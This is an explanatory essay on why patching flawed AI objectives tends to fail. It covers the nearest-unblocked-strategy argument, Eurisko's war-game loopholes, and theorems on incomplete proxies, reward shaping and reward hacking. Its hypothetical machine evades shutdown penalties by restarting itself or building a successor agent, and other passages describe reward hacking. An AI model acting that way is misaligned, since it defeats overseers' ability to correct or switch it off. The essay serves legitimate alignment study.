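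The search also has to take place in a rich domain, where the designers can't be sure they have described every relevant similar strategy. Tic-tac-toe isn't rich. If the designers penalise playing in the centre, they can inspect the other eight squares and confirm that none of them is equivalent to it. The program may well choose a corner instead, which lies on three of the eight winning lines, while the centre lies on four. The designers can then penalise the corners too, but this series of patches must end after nine penalties at most, when they run out of squares. A computer can also check every possible grid in advance, because there are only 3^9 = 19,683 ways to fill it with crosses, noughts and blanks.

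The last condition is that the designers have no exact specification of what they value. Chess does not meet this condition. Nobody can list all the good moves, but the rules define checkmate exactly. A chess program can use that definition as its objective, so a stronger search only finds better ways to win, and nobody has to keep patching the objective. If the program instead earned points for captured pieces, its objective would be a proxy for winning, and it might keep taking pawns when it could give checkmate.

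Yudkowsky also describes a case in which an exact goal doesn't help: a very early chess program that keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmers forbid that, it may throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. The program does this because its search is weak, so more capability would fix the problem, whereas in the heroin story more capability brings the problem back.

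He expects real tasks to meet all three conditions, mainly because human values are complicated in ways that ordinary words hide. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very irregular boundary. Similarly, "make people happy, but not in a bad way" sounds simple, but it helps only a machine that already has the designers' full concept of a bad way, and a handful of patches conveys only small parts of that concept. This complexity is also the best reason to think that new high-scoring plans will mostly be bad, since a plan can raise happiness while damaging anything the objective leaves out.

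The companion page *Patch resistant* names this sort of problem. Someone who calls a problem *patch-resistant* thinks that most simple solutions will fail to resolve it and will just regenerate it somewhere else. Hibbard's six conditions are the kind of repair the page warns against. The term expresses a judgement, so applying it to a problem is not evidence that the judgement is correct. It also doesn't mean that the problem is unsolvable.

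The page traces most alleged cases either to the complexity of human values or to the fact that some steps, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. Suppose a machine deletes its own shutdown function. Its designers subtract a million points for deleting or obstructing the function, so it writes another function that restarts it after the shutdown. They subtract a million points for running after a shutdown, so it builds a separate agent to carry on its work while it is off. The size of the penalties makes no difference because each new plan avoids the existing ones. The complexity of human values doesn't explain this example, since "switched off" is much easier to define than "happy". The machine keeps finding ways around the penalties because staying switched on helps with almost any objective.

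*Patch resistant* also compares patching with an episode from the history of AI. A ringing burglar alarm probably means a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake. Programmers who represented knowledge in formal logic had to write increasingly intricate rules for such exceptions. Causal models, which record what causes what, later handled them compactly. The page presents this as a warning, but the patching did end, because researchers found a better representation. The page's pessimism about values also depends on the claim that they consist of many independent parts, so getting one right doesn't help with the rest. That claim may fit a programmer with a list of rules better than a network trained on a vast amount of human writing.

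### Designs that might avoid the series

In the comments on Yudkowsky's page, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, accepted most of the argument but doubted that it would matter. He thought nobody was likely to build a system to maximise an explicit goal minus some ad hoc exceptions, because that "looks totally doomed". In his view, people who want something they can't define have to build a system that doesn't maximise anything they have defined. He therefore took the argument as a reason to reject a whole family of designs, and expected sensible people to be working on others.

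Yudkowsky replied that the real disagreement might be over whether advanced systems will search a rich space for the highest-scoring option. He thought they would, and supposed that Christiano disagreed because he had in mind agents that act on human approval. Yudkowsky bet that such agents would turn out to do the same kind of search once someone worked out their design in detail. He also promised to edit the page to make clear that the problem depends on such a search, a rich domain, and values that nobody can write down precisely. The three preconditions presumably came from that edit.

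Christiano's point is a strong objection to the heroin story as a forecast, but a weaker objection to the general argument about patches. Although nobody writes out the objective by hand in RLHF, the training algorithm still optimizes a numerical reward, and developers still add terms to it.

Stuart Armstrong, who also works on AI safety, proposed using the patches as examples for a machine to learn from. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, he described a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and the pattern repeats with red, mauve-turquoise and black enamelled vases. Armstrong wanted the robot to learn what these prohibitions have in common, which is that it shouldn't break vases. He hoped a machine could generalize much further, so that from rules against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using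 bleach on paintings and obeying drunk people, it might work out that it shouldn't imprison small children.

A machine that could generalise from specific penalties would write the broad penalty that its designers couldn't. But a few examples fit many rules, which is the same problem that Yudkowsky's smileys raised for a recogniser. If a machine has the penalties on heroin and cocaine as examples, it might learn "don't cause anyone to take illegal drugs" or "don't do things to people against their will", since both fit. The first rule forbids advertising heroin but permits altering people's brains against their will, while the second does the opposite.

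One commenter on Armstrong's post was more hopeful, because neural networks tend to settle on simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a rule about white vases. Another replied that this helps only when the simpler rule is the one people want. If people deliver reward by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" may be the simplest rule. Armstrong had raised a similar worry when he asked whether a machine could learn from patches without simply learning to manipulate the people who supply them. He later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post, but he didn't say what he now rejected.

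### Training that rewards without a reward-seeker

The argument so far assumes that something picks the top row of the table. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce systems that try to do this, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot that earns reward for putting away trash learns to notice trash and pick it up. It may also learn that a button delivers the reward, but its training hasn't strengthened any tendency to seek out the button. He pointed out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that have genetic fitness as their goal.

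If Turner is right, a patched system won't necessarily look for a way around the penalty, because neither the score nor the penalty is its goal. A plan it never tries during training also receives no reward. In that case, k is only the number of bad plans the system happens to try during training, which could be far smaller than the number that exist.

But the training algorithm is an optimiser too, and it reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a Redwood Research essay, compares several theories of what might drive powerful AI systems, including reward itself, a patchwork of habits, or some almost arbitrary long-term goal. These theories share the justification that a system with any of these motives would score well in training. For example, if the cleaning robot knocks over a flowerpot by accident and this raises its score,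 training makes it more likely to do so again, whether or not it has any notion of points.

The robot's motives start to matter when it moves to a house without flowerpots. Redwood Research uses "motivation" for a pattern that favours actions it expects to lead to a particular outcome. If that outcome is reward, the robot may work out that spilling a bag of flour would register as dirt. If it is knocking over flowerpots, the robot has no reason to spill the flour. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in use, depending on the motive behind it. It also acknowledges that the model leaves out how a system's motives might change through its own reflection.

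Turner's objection is therefore strongest against the end of the heroin story, where a finished machine finds a new plan by itself. It is a much weaker defense of a series of patches that designers make while training continues. Turner has since written that language models often find unintended ways to complete their tasks, which he distinguishes from seeking reward for its own sake. He also now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he thought in 2022, because a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

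Selection can favour a rule that cheats, even though the rule has no motives. This happened in Eurisko, a much older program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University. Eurisko modified and combined concepts and rules of thumb, and gave each one a number for its worth. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes a rule whose worth kept rising even though it did nothing useful. The rule looked for the new concepts with the highest worth and entered its own name as their creator.

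### Eurisko and the war game

Eurisko became better known for winning a war game called Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, making about fifty design choices per ship, and the fleets then fought. The organisers presumably wanted contests between plausible fleets and used their rulebooks as a proxy for that. Lenat wrote in *EURISKO*, his 1983 account of the program, that the game's designers had modelled the game on a computer and concluded that about twenty giant ships would be best. Most entrants brought similar fleets.

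Lenat gave Eurisko a fleet of that kind to start from. It altered the designs, fought simulated battles and kept what won, over some 10,000 battles by Johnson's count. Its fleet for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, 75 of them slow, heavily armoured vessels with many small missile weapons. In a typical tournament battle, Eurisko lost about fifteen ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost about five, leaving 81 against 15. Within a few more exchanges, the opponent had no ships left. Eurisko's fleet also included a tiny, agile ship that hardly any weapon could hit. If the battle went badly, every other ship could withdraw behind it, undergo repairs and start again. In the final, Lenat explained this to his opponent, who did a few calculations and surrendered.

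Lenat described Eurisko's discoveries as loopholes rather than naval insights. For example, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship could fight on as before.

The organisers responded by changing the rules. In a draft titled *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications*, Housman (1982) proposed limiting the supply of missiles, giving every attacker some chance of hitting a fighter, and dropping repairs from tournament play. He also proposed stopping designers from buying single weapons just to absorb damage, as Eurisko had done with its lasers. He planned to use the changes in consolation games until officials adopted any of them. Lenat confirms that the organisers banned repairs, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless.

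They also announced the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament, Lenat told Johnson. That would have been too little time for Eurisko a year earlier, but by then it had general rules of thumb about the game, most of which still applied. One was to choose values that are nearly, but not quite, extreme. Eurisko won again with a fleet of mostly very fast ships with no armour. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* later offered the case as a real example of the problem, and quoted Lenat's remark that the rule changes had introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. One loophole let a damaged ship sink itself so that it wouldn't slow down the rest of the fleet.

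This supports the claim that a strong search will find a new exploit after a patch, but it is poor evidence that the new exploit will resemble the old one. The 1982 fleet was nearly the reverse of its predecessor, although both had many ships and no big guns. The organisers also rewrote many rules at once, which differs from adding a single penalty.

Lenat also guided the search himself. Every morning he went through the results, discarding bad rules and rewarding good ones, and he credited himself with about 60 percent of the 1981 win. A similar but less extreme fleet came second that year, so another entrant had found the same weakness.

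Most of the evidence comes from Lenat, and some retellings exaggerate it. Johnson wrote that the 1981 event chose a national champion. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's check of the record, counts three such tournaments in the United States that year, each with a different winner and no play-off. It lists the 1981 fleet ship by ship but reports finding no list for 1982.

The organisers planned another rule change for 1983, a ban on the fuel tanks that ships could drop to gain speed. Eurisko never played under that rule. Lenat said the organisers told him they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stayed away.

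## Theorems on objectives that are incomplete or slightly wrong

Yudkowsky expected patches to keep failing because an objective leaves out so much of what people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a similar idea mathematically and shows when it holds.

### Attributes, a budget and a floor

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s_1, ..., s_L), one for each attribute that people value. The true utility U(s) rises with each attribute if the rest stay the same. Attributes also use up resources, so a cost function C(s) rises with each of them, and a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute has a floor b_i, the lowest value it can take.

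In the model, people can change the world only through a robot, and they can tell it about only J of the L attributes, where J is smaller than L. The robot's proxy rises with each attribute it includes and ignores the rest. The only assumption about the robot's search is that the robot moves through feasible states and eventually brings the proxy score as close as possible to its maximum. A patch adds an attribute to the proxy, which raises J by one.

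By Theorem 1, if the robot settles in a final state s*, then s*_k = b_k for every attribute k that the proxy omits, so each omitted attribute ends at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy score, then use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the proxy includes. The score would rise, so s* could not have been the highest-scoring state. The robot lowers the omitted attributes to free resources, not out of hostility to them.

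This does no great harm if the omitted attributes hardly matter. Theorem 2 identifies the cases in which it does. Choose any level of true utility u, however low, and call optimisation *u-costly* if it eventually brings true utility down to u or below. The theorem links two conditions and proves that each implies the other:

- For every u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact.
- For every u, every incomplete proxy and every attribute k it omits, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever the floor b_k is below B.

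A set of this kind is *compact* if it includes its boundary and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Here, that means changing the world far enough in any direction leads to states that are either infeasible or worth less than u. Because the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, one of those states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an omitted attribute and raise a mentioned one, provided the floor is low enough. The resulting state scores higher than any feasible state worth u or more, so a robot that gets close enough to the maximum proxy score must end up in a state worth less than u.

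The condition can fail. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), which studies when maximising a proxy does harm, gives an example with two attributes, x and y. The true utility is x + 2y, the proxy is y alone, and x + y cannot exceed 5. Each unit of x that the robot gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much. At x = −100 and y = 105 the true utility is 110, and it keeps rising as the robot trades more x for y. The acceptable states therefore never run out, and the incomplete proxy does no damage.

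Diminishing returns rule out cases like this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂C/∂s_i), which is roughly how much utility people gain for each unit of resources spent on it. If every attribute's sensitivity keeps falling towards zero as the attribute grows, and two further technical assumptions hold, compactness follows. So the theorem covers the ordinary case where people value the first few units of something most.

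Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that ranks posts for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. As the system optimizes this proxy, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also tried every other pair of attributes, and each eventually left the designers worse off than at the start.

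### What each added attribute buys

An illustration with invented numbers, which is not theirs, shows what the theorems mean for patches. Let the true value be ln s_1 + ln s_2 + ln s_3 + ln s_4, so that an attribute matters more when it is scarce. The four attributes can add up to at most 100, none can fall below 0.01, and each starts at 20, which gives a value of 11.98. The proxy is the same sum with some of the attributes missing. (Logarithms don't exist for negative numbers, but if you record ln s_i instead of s_i, the example fits the model exactly.)

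| Attributes in the proxy | State after full optimisation | True value |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −9.2 |
| Two | 49.99, 49.99, 0.01, 0.01 | −1.4 |
| Three | 33.33, 33.33, 33.33, 0.01 | 5.9 |
| Four | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 12.9 |

Each patch helps by a similar amount, but every incomplete version is still worse than leaving the robot switched off, which keeps the starting value of 11.98. A designer who compared each version only with the one before would miss this and conclude that patching works. Only the last patch makes the robot worth running, because it turns the proxy into the true objective.

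The damage also comes late. If the proxy includes three attributes and the robot wastes nothing, the robot first uses the 20 idle units of budget and only then starts to drain the fourth attribute.

| Omitted attribute | Each of the other three | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (start) | 20 | 8.99 | 11.98 |
| 20 | 26.67 | 9.85 | 12.85 |
| 10 | 30 | 10.20 | 12.51 |
| 5 | 31.67 | 10.37 | 11.98 |
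| 1 | 33 | 10.49 | 10.49 |
| 0.01 | 33.33 | 10.52 | 5.91 |

Under the three-attribute proxy, the true value peaks at 12.85, close to the 12.88 that a complete objective would achieve. Between the last two rows, the proxy score rises by 0.03 while the true value falls by 4.6. People would have gained from the incomplete proxy if the robot had stopped while the omitted attribute was still above about 5.

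A high enough floor on the attributes can prevent this. If no attribute could fall below 10, full optimisation with one, two or three attributes would give 11.2, 12.0 and 12.5. The two-attribute proxy would then end where it started, and the three-attribute proxy would end above the start. This is one of Neth's objections to Theorem 2, which shows that an incomplete proxy would be ruinous if the floors were low enough but does not show that they are. Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a worst possible value. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, no proxy can drive utility arbitrarily low, but a proxy can still do harm.

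Neth replaces compactness with a condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. By Theorem 1, a robot that settles in a final state takes every missing attribute to its floor, so under Actual Balance that final state is worse than today's. In the logarithm example, the best state with one attribute at a floor of 0.01 is worth 5.9, so Actual Balance holds. With a floor of 10, the best such state is worth 12.5, so the condition fails.

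This condition comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it already includes the judgement that losing the attribute would be worse than the status quo. But designers can sometimes check it by asking, for each thing they have left out, whether any gain elsewhere would make up for losing it completely. This is easy to answer for the cat in the cleaning robot's house, but it is harder to identify what else they have left out.

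Both sets of results describe where the robot ends up, not how long it takes to get there. Within the model, they are strong evidence that patches tend to fail as optimisation pressure grows, because they cover every incomplete proxy and every search method that reaches the maximum. They even support the claim that no series of patches succeeds, as long as each patch adds one attribute and the list never becomes complete. How well the results describe a real system depends on whether that system can move resources around freely and gets anywhere near the maximum.

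### Holding the rest still

Half of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is about ways to avoid this problem. The simplest is to forbid the robot to change any attribute that the proxy omits. Let K be the set of omitted attributes, and set the proxy equal to the true utility with those attributes fixed at their starting values, U(s_J, s_K^(0)). Proposition 2 is that the proxy equals the true utility as long as the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, so any increase in the proxy is an equal increase in true utility.

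In the logarithm example, the robot can no longer take anything from the omitted attributes, so it can only spend the idle 20 units. A proxy with one attribute now gives 12.68 instead of −9.2, while two attributes give 12.79 and three give 12.85. Holding the omitted attributes still therefore improves the one-attribute proxy more than adding two attributes without holding the rest still, which gives only 5.9. The benefit is limited, though, because a robot with a one-attribute proxy could have done nothing if the starting state had used the whole budget.

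A rule against side effects is itself an addition to a flawed objective, and here it works. Unlike a penalty for a known bad behaviour, it covers every omitted attribute at once, including those nobody has thought of. This breadth also makes it hard to build, because designers would have to keep a robot from affecting a large set of things they can't list. Researchers have tried to approximate such a rule by penalising change to the world as a whole, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect a robust version to remain difficult.

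### Changing the proxy as the world changes

The other approach is to keep updating the proxy. At regular intervals, people check the state of the world and give the robot a new proxy, keep the old one or switch the robot off. Without further assumptions, this guarantees no improvement, because a robot could raise its proxy score by destroying a huge amount of an omitted attribute to gain a tiny amount of a mentioned one. The best result people can guarantee against such a robot is zero, by switching it off immediately (Proposition 3).

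Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* robot, which doesn't waste resources. It may still lower an omitted attribute, but only when that is needed to raise the proxy. Under Theorem 3, people should include in the proxy the J attributes with the highest sensitivity in the current state, meaning those on which another unit of resources would do the most good. Within some region around the current state, any efficient move that raises this proxy also raises true utility, because it shifts resources from attributes where they do less good to attributes where they do more.

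In a second example, the true value is again the sum of four logarithms, but the attributes start at 40, 30, 20 and 10, which uses the whole budget and gives a value of 12.39. The sensitivity of an attribute is 1/s_i, so the fourth is the most sensitive, and people reward the robot only for increasing that one. In the worst case, the robot takes everything it needs from the third attribute, the most sensitive of the other three. The true value still rises at first, reaching 12.51 when the third and fourth attributes are both at 15. If the robot continues until the third is at 10 and the fourth is at 20, the true value is back to 12.39. Going further leaves people worse off than at the start, so they have to change the proxy before that point.

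Proposition 4 relates the robot's speed to how often people need to intervene. If the robot moves at a speed below ε and people intervene every δ units of time, it can travel at most εδ between interventions. As long as that distance keeps it inside the safe region, each period brings an improvement. In the example, people have ten days to intervene before the gain disappears if the robot shifts one unit a day from one attribute to the other, and half a day if it shifts twenty.

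The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive. In the worst case above, this happens at 40, 30, 15 and 15, because two attributes are now tied as the most sensitive and the proxy can include only one. Improving further, up to 12.88, requires both remedies together. In Proposition 5, people reward the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes while the robot holds all the others fixed. Starting from 40, 30, 20 and 10, the robot first brings the 40 and the 10 to 25 each, and then does the same with the 30 and the 20. Two small proxies used in sequence reach the best possible state, while a fixed proxy that names three attributes ends at 5.9.

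This isn't patching in the usual sense, because old terms leave the proxy when new ones come in, and the proxy never gets any closer to a full description of what people want. What it needs instead are favourable conditions:

- The robot must be efficient, so that it never destroys something valuable for a trivial gain.
- It must change the world slowly compared with the time people take to notice and respond.
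- It must not hinder people when they change the proxy or switch it off.

The programmers in the heroin story lost control because the last of these conditions failed. Slow change is also harder to guarantee with a more capable machine, so the conditions are easiest to meet when the machine is weak.

Neth also objects that people would need to know too much. A different attribute may need attention in each state, so they must be able to measure every attribute at some point, and they must know the true utility to work out the sensitivities. If they could do all that, they would hardly need a proxy. This is a serious problem for the version that reaches the best possible state, but it overstates what the more modest version needs. When the proxy mentions only one attribute, people only have to recognise which attribute most needs more resources, without putting numbers on their values. They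 often know that an attribute has too little before they can say how much it is worth.

Neth's own suggestion requires even less. People would build the best proxy they can, let the system optimise it, and stop the system when things get worse. They need to know only whether true utility is going up or down. Neth admits that even this can be hard to tell, because harm may appear after a delay and may have other causes, such as a natural disaster. The method also works only if the system lets people switch it off.

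### Objectives that agree almost everywhere

These theorems concern objectives that leave something out, but a complete objective can still contain errors. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) examine systems whose objectives pass a demanding test of similarity to human values but are still slightly wrong. They call such an objective *catastrophic* if stronger and stronger optimisation of it always reduces true value to the lowest level possible.

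In the smallest example, an agent controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. If both trains go straight, nothing goes wrong. An unnecessary turn causes a delay, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

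The agent agrees with people about three of the four settings, but it will still choose the crash if it optimises strongly enough. One of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues describe starts with a probability for each setting, multiplies it by e^(kg), where g is the agent's value and k is its optimising power, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, people can expect a value of 0.50 before optimisation. At k = 1 this is still 0.49, so a weak agent would look only slightly careless, but it falls to 0.26 at k = 10 and to less than 0.01 at k = 50.

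Suppose a world has finitely many states and people give none of them a full score of 1. A catastrophic proxy then exists whenever the test allows even one state to be scored wrongly (Theorem 4.1). With four settings, designers can check them all and correct the value of the crash. Twenty switches give 2^20 = 1,048,576 settings, and an error in one of them can be enough for a catastrophe.

The more states people regard as perfect, the more errors a proxy must contain to be catastrophic. If they regard m states as perfect, it must be wrong about all m and at least one other state, because any perfect state that kept its top score would remain an acceptable choice for the optimiser. With 50 perfect states out of 1,000, that means at least 51 errors (Theorem 4.2, which assumes that people assign at least three different values). A test that allowed errors on at most 5 percent of states would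 therefore rule out a catastrophic proxy, but an objective that passed could still lead to results well short of the best.

In a continuous world, no test of this kind is strict enough. Suppose designers require the agent's value to differ from the human value by more than α in less than a fraction β of cases, drawn at random from a smooth distribution. Theorem 5.1 shows that for any human values and any positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes this test. The proxy is the human value function with a thin spike added to give the worst state the top score, plus smaller adjustments to keep the function continuous and on the right scale. If one random case in a million lands on the spike, a test with 1,000 cases will miss it 99.9 percent of the time. This is a precise version of the worry about Hibbard's face recogniser.

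A patch can remove a known spike. But the patched objective is still only known to be right in most cases, so the theorem still applies. Deliberately testing the worst state would help a little, since it would exclude proxies that end exactly there, but not those that end arbitrarily close to it.

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies *exist*, but they do not address how often training would produce one. They describe their spiked function as "not particularly natural" and expect that the most natural objectives to pass a strict test would suit people well. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each objective. Neural networks seem biased toward simple functions, but how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, so this bias alone does not determine those likelihoods. Yudkowsky also left them open when he counted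 the rules a learner could choose from.

### The right attributes in the wrong proportions

Neth also pointed out that a proxy can be wrong even if it omits nothing. It may combine the attributes too simply, for example by adding x and y when people value one much more. It may also include an attribute people don't care about because that attribute has so far been correlated with one they do care about. Neth notes that the proof of Theorem 1 covers this last case, since it assumes only that the proxy increases with the attributes it includes.

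Cross and colleagues studied *tradeoff proxies*, which rise with every attribute that people value and differ from human values only in the rates at which they exchange one attribute for another. An optimiser with such a proxy ends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. However, some states on the frontier are terrible. Theorem 6.1 shows that, if the attributes are bounded, optimising some tradeoff proxy brings true value down to η or below if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less.

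One example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It can buy expensive ingredients for a few good meals or cheap ones for many bad meals. At one end of the frontier, it serves as many meals as possible and nobody enjoys them. Some objective that rewards both attributes scores highest at exactly that point, so rewarding both does not guarantee a compromise between them.

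The damage from wrong weights depends heavily on how wrong they are and on the agent's budget. When each attribute is valued by its logarithm and the budget is 100, an optimiser divides the budget in proportion to the weights. If the true weights are equal and the proxy uses 4, 3, 2 and 1, the robot ends at 40, 30, 20 and 10, which is worth 12.39, more than the starting state. Giving one attribute four times its proper weight yields 12.02, still slightly above the start. Giving it ten times its proper weight yields 10.5, which is below the start but well above the 5.9 that results from omitting one attribute. Theorem 6.1 also allows weights so lopsided that the value falls to −9.2, but designers who had the right list of attributes and a rough sense of their proportions wouldn't choose such weights.

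The result changes if returns don't diminish. Suppose people value 2a + b, the proxy is a + 2b, and a and b can add up to at most 10. The best state has a = 10 and is worth 20. The robot chooses b = 10, which is worth 10 and is the worst state on the frontier, even though the proxy's weights are off by much less than a factor of ten. So adding a missing attribute with a badly guessed weight may help a great deal or very little.

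Cross and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't rely on testing an objective before releasing a system, and should also limit how hard the system optimises. They mention quantilizers, which pick at random from the better options instead of taking the best one.

### Why an employer may prefer to pay a fixed wage

Economists had reached a similar conclusion about people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start with the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. If the tests measure basic skills perfectly and nothing measures the rest, the best bonus for each unit of effort on basic skills is B_1 − dB_2. Here B_1 and B_2 are the values of one more unit of effort on tested and untested skills, and d is the untested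 effort that each extra unit of tested effort displaces. If B_1 is 10, B_2 is 8 and d is 0.5, the bonus should be 6. If B_2 is 20 instead, the bonus should be zero, even though the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

A stronger theorem covers a builder who works on someone's home. The builder divides a single supply of effort between things the owner can measure, such as finishing on time, and things the owner can't, such as attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This holds even for a builder who doesn't mind risk, so the purpose of the fixed wage isn't to spare the builder an uncertain income. The result assumes that people do a certain amount of work willingly without a bonus. A system that learns everything from its reward has no equivalent of this willingness, so with no reward it would learn nothing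 useful. The parallel is closer for a language model that already behaves acceptably before it is trained on a reward. In that case, optimizing the proxy less strongly may preserve more of what the proxy omits.

The same field also has a clear result in favour of extra terms. In an earlier model where the agent has only one task, an additional signal improves the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's actions that the existing signals lack. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains this result and adds that even a very noisy signal can qualify. By this standard, a sensor that could tell whether dirt came from the floor or the bin would be worth adding to the cleaning robot's reward. But because the model has only one task, it leaves out the risk that the agent will neglect one task for another. After 25 years of work on such problems,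 Holmström considers strong financial incentives within firms potentially "very dysfunctional", and cites the managers at the bank Wells Fargo who sold phony accounts to increase their bonuses.

Employers can also restrict what else an employee does. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that a firm should limit private business on company time most strictly when the employee's real work is hardest to measure. A salesperson on commission can have more freedom than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work.

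## Theorems on added reward terms and on the strength of optimisation

Programmers often add terms to a reward that is already sound. If a system earns points only when it reaches a distant goal, it may wander for a long time before it earns any, so they also give it small rewards for progress, which they call *shaping*. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point.

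The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduce the problem to four positions in a row. Each step loses 1 point, except the last step, into the goal, which earns 100. Riding straight to the goal from the far end earns 97. Suppose the designers add 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so every trip forward and back earns 1 point. With no time limit, riding back and forth eventually earns more than reaching the goal. If the designers also subtract 3 points for each step away from the goal, the same trip loses 2 points, as it did before they added anything.

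### Terms that are always safe

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this repair. The designers give every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which might reflect how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s' they add the term

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Over T steps, the discounted terms add up to

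[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + ... = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the γ^T term shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, leaving −Φ(s_0), which depends only on where the system starts. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy is still the best. Without discounting, the condition amounts to requiring that the added terms sum to zero around any cycle, which lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give as an intuition.

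*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves the converse, that any other added term may lead to a worse policy unless the designers assume something more about the environment. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged.) Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a safe term only works like a hint at the start of learning, because a system that starts with suitable estimates of how good each action is will make the same updates throughout learning without the term.

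A reward term that is safe in every environment leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can't correct a wrong goal. If dumping dirt ranks above vacuuming, it will still rank higher after any amount of safe shaping. Correcting the goal requires a term that changes the ranking, and no general theorem rules out harm if the designers get that term wrong.

The cleaning robot from the beginning shows the difference. It earns points each time it dumps dirt and vacuums it up again. A penalty of one point per gram leaving the bin would bring this loop's total to zero. The penalty changes which behaviour is best, so it isn't a safe term in Ng and colleagues' sense. It works because it correctly treats emptying the bin onto the floor as undoing the cleaning. Checking for loops would not reveal the flowerpot problem, because the soil goes only one way.

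Designers who know the environment can change the reward in more ways without changing the best policy. For example, they can penalise an action that the best policy never takes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. But these changes don't correct a wrong goal either.

### Proxies that never rank a worse policy higher

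A designer might settle for less than a perfect reward. Perhaps the proxy can be crude, as long as raising it never lowers the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a definition. Let J_1(π) and J_2(π) be the total rewards that policy π can expect under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π' with

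J_1(π) < J_1(π') and J_2(π) > J_2(π').

If it contains no such policies, the pair is *unhackable*. One reward may rank two policies equally where the other ranks one higher, but the two rewards may never rank them in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean.

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Does the proxy prefer a worse choice? |
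|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone over the bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom over the kitchen alone |

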